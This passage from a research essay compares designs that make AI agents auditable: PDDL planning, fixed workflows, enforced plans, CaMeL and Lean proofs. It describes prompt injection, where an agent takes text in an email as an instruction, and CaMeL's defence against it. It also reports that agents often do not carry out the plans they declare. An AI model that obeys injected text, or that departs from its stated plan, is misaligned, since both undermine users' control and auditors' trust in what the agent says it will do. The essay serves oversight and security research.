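Laule and colleagues found a real case of this. In one of their domains, a robot moves rings between pegs and cannot take a ring from underneath another. The description did not state this rule, and the model often left it out of the domain file. Having a second model review the plans raised the share of ring problems that ended in a working plan from 40% to 93%. But the model that wrote the domain file solved 97% when it planned directly, so it could evidently follow the rule in a plan even when it failed to write the rule down.

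The table gives measured error rates. In the first four rows, people supplied a correct domain file, and an error is a problem file that differs in meaning from the reference file. In the last two rows, the model wrote both files, and an error is a plan that failed in the simulated task.

| Test | Model | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, 2024 | GPT-4o | 75% |
| Rosa and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4.1-mini | 16–73% |
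| Rosa and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0–7% |
| Rosa and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| PDDLCoder, 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 29% |
| PDDLCoder, 2026 | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 8.5% |

*Planetarium* (2024) found that 94% of GPT-4o's problem files looked valid but only 25% were correct. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found that in simple domains the leading models produced few or no files that looked valid but were wrong. But each run had only about 60 problems, so even a run without errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. At an error rate of 1%, a company with 1,000 jobs a day would get about ten wrong problem files a day, and the plan for every one could pass a validator.

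Problems that involve time or quantities are harder to assess. Of the files GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 produced, 93% to 100% passed all the automatic checks, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. The comparison was strict, so some files that failed it may still have described the task correctly. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), which tested informal goals from video games, also found high accuracy overall but reported subtle errors, including false positives.

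Using another language model to check the translation helps only somewhat. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of their critic model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three of the seven files that misrepresented the task and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. A stronger critic might do better. But the usual measurements compare a translation with a known correct answer, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that no such answer exists for a new domain.

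Someone who knows the task therefore still has to read the files. This is much less work than writing them, and the formal version makes it easier to fix a mistake permanently. If an engineer adds "pipe empty" to the preconditions for opening the housing, every later plan will include draining the pipe first. The domain file needs a careful review only when it changes, but problem files are ongoing work because each new job can introduce a new error.

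Many users cannot read PDDL. Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the formal problem back to the user, who could then correct it. But if a language model writes the explanation, it might mention draining the pipe because the manual does, which would hide the fact that the PDDL file omits it. MYCIN's method would be safer. A fixed template for each part of the file would produce "Before opening the housing: the valve must be closed", and a maintenance engineer would probably notice that draining the pipe was missing.

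## Agents that act through written plans, programs and proofs, 2023 to 2026

Planner hybrids need a formal description of the world, which someone has to check. Developers can make a model commit to something readable without this description. They can fix the steps of a task in advance, have the model write a program before it acts, or accept its answer only with a proof that a computer can check. The model itself is still opaque, so an auditor can read what it committed to but not how it decided.

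### A fixed workflow for repairing software

In a fixed workflow, developers choose the order of the steps and a language model does the work within each one. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the model as having no authority over the sequence as a whole. A free agent instead chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, tested a fixed workflow for repairing software:

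1. The model reads a bug report and the project's list of files, and names the files that probably need changes. A search for similar text adds a few more.
2. It sees an outline of those files, picks the relevant functions, and narrows them down to the lines to edit.
3. It writes 40 candidate patches.
4. It writes tests that reproduce the bug. The system runs these and the project's own tests on the patches, then takes a majority vote among the best ones.

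If the final patch is wrong, the record shows where the workflow failed. The first step found the right files for 82% of the bugs. The candidates included a correct patch for 126 of the 300 problems, but a correct one was selected in the last step for only 96, so better selection alone could have fixed up to 30 more. Finding the mistake is harder in the record of an agent that chooses its own steps, because the agent may take 30 or 40 turns and each depends on the ones before.

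The 300 problems came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues in Python projects. The table compares Agentless with some free agents of the time.

| System | Model | Solved | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 | $2.19 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 | $0.57 |
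| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 | $7.04 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 18.0% | $2.51 | $13.94 |

Agentless solved more problems than any open-source agent, although Moatless was cheaper per solved problem. The best commercial system reached 43%, but its makers had not released its code. In 2024, the more readable design involved little or no loss of capability, and it was a clear improvement on SWE-agent.

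### How free agents caught up

Most later results use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people have confirmed are solvable. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists scores for mini-SWE-agent, an agent that gives the model little more than a command line. It solved 9.0% of the problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 58.4% with OpenAI's o3, and 74.2% with Gemini 3 Pro. The software around the model stayed minimal, so nearly all of the improvement came from the models.

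Workflows also improved, but by less. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model specifically for the steps of an Agentless-style workflow. The model solved 60.4% of problems, the best workflow result at the time, using 40 patches and 40 tests per problem. With one of each, it solved 48.0%. After further training on 5,000 recorded agent runs, it solved 48.6% as a free agent in a single attempt, so the workflow's lead came mostly from extra attempts.

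Some models did much better in a workflow than as free agents. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 57.6% of the problems in a workflow. As a free agent in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026), it solved 30.3% of a sample of 100. The workflow again had 40 candidate patches to choose from, so the gap overstates what the fixed steps contributed.

The 74.2% and 60.4% scores come from different models, so comparing them isn't a fair test of whether general ability has overtaken a structure that people designed, although the result looks like another case of Sutton's bitter lesson. A fair test would also run Gemini 3 Pro through the workflow, where it might well score higher than Kimi-Dev did.

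### Does structure hold back strong models?

Many developers believe that prescribed steps help weak models and hold back strong ones. In September 2026, Raschka passed on a colleague's advice to archive old files of instructions for coding agents. He thought the guidance could constrain newer models and lead to worse solutions, though he would keep some files so that the model doesn't have to work out the same routines again. This view is based on practical experience, not measurement.

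Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured the effect of explicit plans by running the same models in three ways. In the first, the model acted one step at a time without a plan. In the second, it wrote a plan and kept it as text to refer to, much like the to-do lists in many coding agents. In the third, separate software enforced the plan by controlling which step came next. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

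| Model | No plan | Plan as text | Best enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% |

DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models without a plan, gained 6 percentage points from an enforced plan, while the weaker two gained 15 and 16. This supports the first half of the developers' belief but not the second, since the plan still helped the strongest model. The pattern varied between tasks. DeepSeek and Gemma gained almost the same amount in ALFWorld, a simulation of household jobs, where DeepSeek rose from 44% to 92% and Gemma from 11% to 60%. DeepSeek gained nothing on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing.

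The last column makes enforced plans look somewhat better than they would be in practice, because it gives the best result from the four kinds that Oota and colleagues tried. A developer would not know in advance which kind would do best. When DeepSeek chose the kind of plan itself, it solved 41.5% of the SWE-bench problems. One of the four kinds tries several plans and keeps the best outcome, which takes more computing.

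A structured workflow made a larger difference in *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark of structural engineering tasks. The full workflow raised the success rate from 22.0% to 82.9% across nine models, and every model improved. Without it, 87% of runs produced an engineering model of the structure, but only 25% produced one that strictly matched the specification. The workflow also included engineering guidance and automatic checks, so the fixed steps may account for only part of the gain.

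Neither study included a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. Among the models tested, there is little evidence that structure makes good models worse, although old instructions written for a weaker model might.

### To-do lists that agents do not follow

A plan kept as text is easy to read but often a poor guide to what the agent does. Oota and colleagues found that on three of four benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs carried out the planned steps in order. The models followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

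These shares are rough, because the automatic check agreed only modestly with two human judges, though the judges agreed with each other no better. Still, the gap is large enough to matter to an auditor. Agre and Chapman argued in 1990 that people use plans as advice, and language models apparently do too. A plan used as advice does not reliably drive the behaviour, so it fails the third test of a record, which an enforced plan passes.

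Reading a plan in advance also gave little indication of whether it would work. A language model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the ratings barely correlated with success (0.18 at most), so approving only the highest-rated plans would have helped very little. DeepSeek's step-by-step plans averaged 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while the plans it used when trying several alternatives averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time.

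### CaMeL and the email task

An agent can also write its plan as a program, which a computer runs exactly as written. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, does this for security. An ordinary agent uses the same model to read emails and web pages and to decide what to do, so it may mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction from its user. CaMeL writes the whole program before it reads any emails or web pages.

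The software developer Simon Willison explains the design with an example in which a user asks an agent to email Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting, using the address in the latest email.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a program with three steps: fetch the latest email, find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder to that address.
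2. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and marks its contents as untrusted.
3. A second model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, so it cannot send anything itself. The interpreter marks the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for that tool. The wording came from the planning model, which saw only trusted text, but the recipient did not. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it.

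Nothing in the email can add a fourth step to the program. An email's contents may affect which branch of a program runs, but the planning model must have written every branch beforehand.

An auditor can therefore read everything the agent might do before it does anything. If she replaces the second step with an address from the company directory, the reminder will go there. The program passes the third test, but it does not show why the planning model wrote this program rather than another. It also does not show how the second model picked an address, which matters if the email contains two addresses.

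### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The loss depends heavily on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

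| Model | AgentDojo version, without CaMeL | AgentDojo version, with CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, without CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 88.4% | 67.0% |

On the AgentDojo tasks, the loss fell from 40 percentage points with GPT-4.1 to 7 with Fable 5. The 7-point figure is uncertain because Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, and the table excludes those refusals. The loss amounts to three of the remaining 45 tasks. Fable 5 also lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench, so a stronger model does not always adapt better to the design.

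Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about what each tool may do, so the losses in the table come from planning without seeing the data, not from blocked actions. This makes the losses an unusually direct measure of how much committing to a readable plan in advance reduces an agent's capability.

Most failures occurred because the need for another action became clear only after the program had started. Suppose a claims agent writes a program to look up a policy, compare the dates and pay or reject the claim. It then emerges from the claimant's letter that a neighbour was driving. An agent not bound to a program would check whether the policy covers other drivers, but the program has no step for that unless the planning model wrote one in advance. Some programs also continued with the wrong data. If a tool had no records for the requested period and returned those for a nearby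 one, the program could use them without detecting the mismatch.

Estimates of how much extra computing CaMeL needs vary. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task run on GPT-4o took about 2.8 times as many tokens with CaMeL as without it. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that its CaMeL run used 6.09 million tokens, more than seven times the 0.82 million used by an undefended agent.

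CaMeL also requires someone to write a rule for every tool. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work at a security start-up, expect these rules to become hard to manage in organisations with hundreds of tools. Developers must also document the exact format of each tool's output, because the planning model has to write code for results it has not seen. Tallam and Miller suggest storing approved programs for common requests. An insurer could then have an auditor check one program carefully and reuse it for thousands of claims, instead of planning and auditing a new program for each claim.

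### Narrowing the gap

Later systems have kept more of the undefended agent's ability. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that its system completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 for CaMeL. In *Kairos* (2026), the success rate on such tasks was 84.6% with the system's protection and 87.0% without it. *AgentSys* used about half as many tokens as CaMeL but four times as many as an undefended agent.

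These comparisons need care because CaMeL's score ranges from 30% to 77% depending on who ran it and with which model. More importantly for legibility, SecureClaw recovers its performance by letting the agent choose one action at a time again. Users get better results and still have protection, but auditors can no longer read a complete program before the agent acts. Requiring that program caused much of the capability loss, so the improvement from removing it is unsurprising.

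RANDORI, an agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), tracks where each value came from, as CaMeL does, but uses an interpreter that its creators have formally verified. They found that some kinds of task needed looser protection, and RANDORI makes developers state each exception explicitly. They tested it only on AgentDojo's banking tasks and with only some of CaMeL's rules. Tasks that require replanning are probably harder for all such systems. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on replanning tasks, and those using GPT-4o lost much more performance than they had on AgentDojo.

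Planning in advance is especially hard when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model cannot know which windows or pop-ups will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write a branch for each situation it could foresee. The average program had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that did not run. A person can still inspect such a program before approving it, but this takes much longer than reading a three-line program that handles an email.

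The approach worked better than one might expect, though with a substantial loss of capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the tasks without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the system solved 28% of those 109 at the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. A small model, UI-TARS, solved 60 of 339 tasks alone and 51 at the first attempt with CaMeL. It reached 77 with CaMeL when the researchers counted the best of three attempts, but a real user would need some way to tell which attempt had succeeded. The extra computing was modest, at 1.88 times the tokens for one attempt.

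### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a reader can trust a result without following the model's reasoning. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if there is a gap. A model can find the proof by any method, including latent reasoning, and the result is equally reliable.

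On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the arguments in the other 400 or so by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A proof checker catches small slips like this, which a tired reader may miss.

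Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives some idea of how much work such proofs take. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed a proof in the 1990s, so the main task was to turn known mathematics into code. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents, working under one researcher, finished the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days. A human-led project with the same aim had begun in 2024 with funding for five years. Formal proof used to require so much labour that mathematicians rarely attempted it for long arguments, but the amount required is falling fast.

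Someone must still check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a model has to prove that an insurer's reserves, r, are always at least as large as its claims, c, and writes this as r − c ≥ 0 using Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero. Subtraction on these numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and the statement is true whatever the reserves are. Lean's kernel will accept a very short proof of it, even if the insurer cannot cover its claims. The robot that opened a pipe full of hot oil had the same problem, because its plan was valid but the description it planned from was faulty.

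A mathematician can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, because it uses only whole numbers and basic arithmetic. A new theorem in a specialised field may depend on pages of definitions, and an error in any of them could make the proof worthless. The reader should also check which axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list automatically. These checks take far less work than checking the proof itself, but they require someone who understands the subject.

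Formal verification extends to agents only where people can state exactly what they want. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to model and verify agents' workflows. For an insurer, a proof could guarantee that a payment program never pays a claim on a lapsed policy, but not that the accident happened as the customer described or that the agent was trying to treat the customer fairly.

### The designs compared

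The last column of the table gives measured costs, which come from different tasks and are not directly comparable.

| Design | What an auditor can read | What stays hidden | Tests of a record | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | The steps and the result of each one | The model's reasoning within a step | Readable, and drives the sequence of steps; incomplete within them | None against open-source agents in 2024; no fair comparison with the strongest models since |
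| Plan as a program (CaMeL) | Every action the agent may take, before it acts | Why the model wrote that program, and how the second model interprets untrusted text | Readable if short, and drives the actions; incomplete on reasons | 5 to 40 percentage points in the tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5; about 2 to 7 times the tokens; a rule for every tool |
| Machine-checked proof | The theorem, its definitions and its axioms | How the model found the proof, and why it chose that approach | Complete for the result, but long proofs are unreadable in practice; does not record what drove the model | 11 days' work by dozens of agents for Fermat's Last Theorem; expert time to check the statement |
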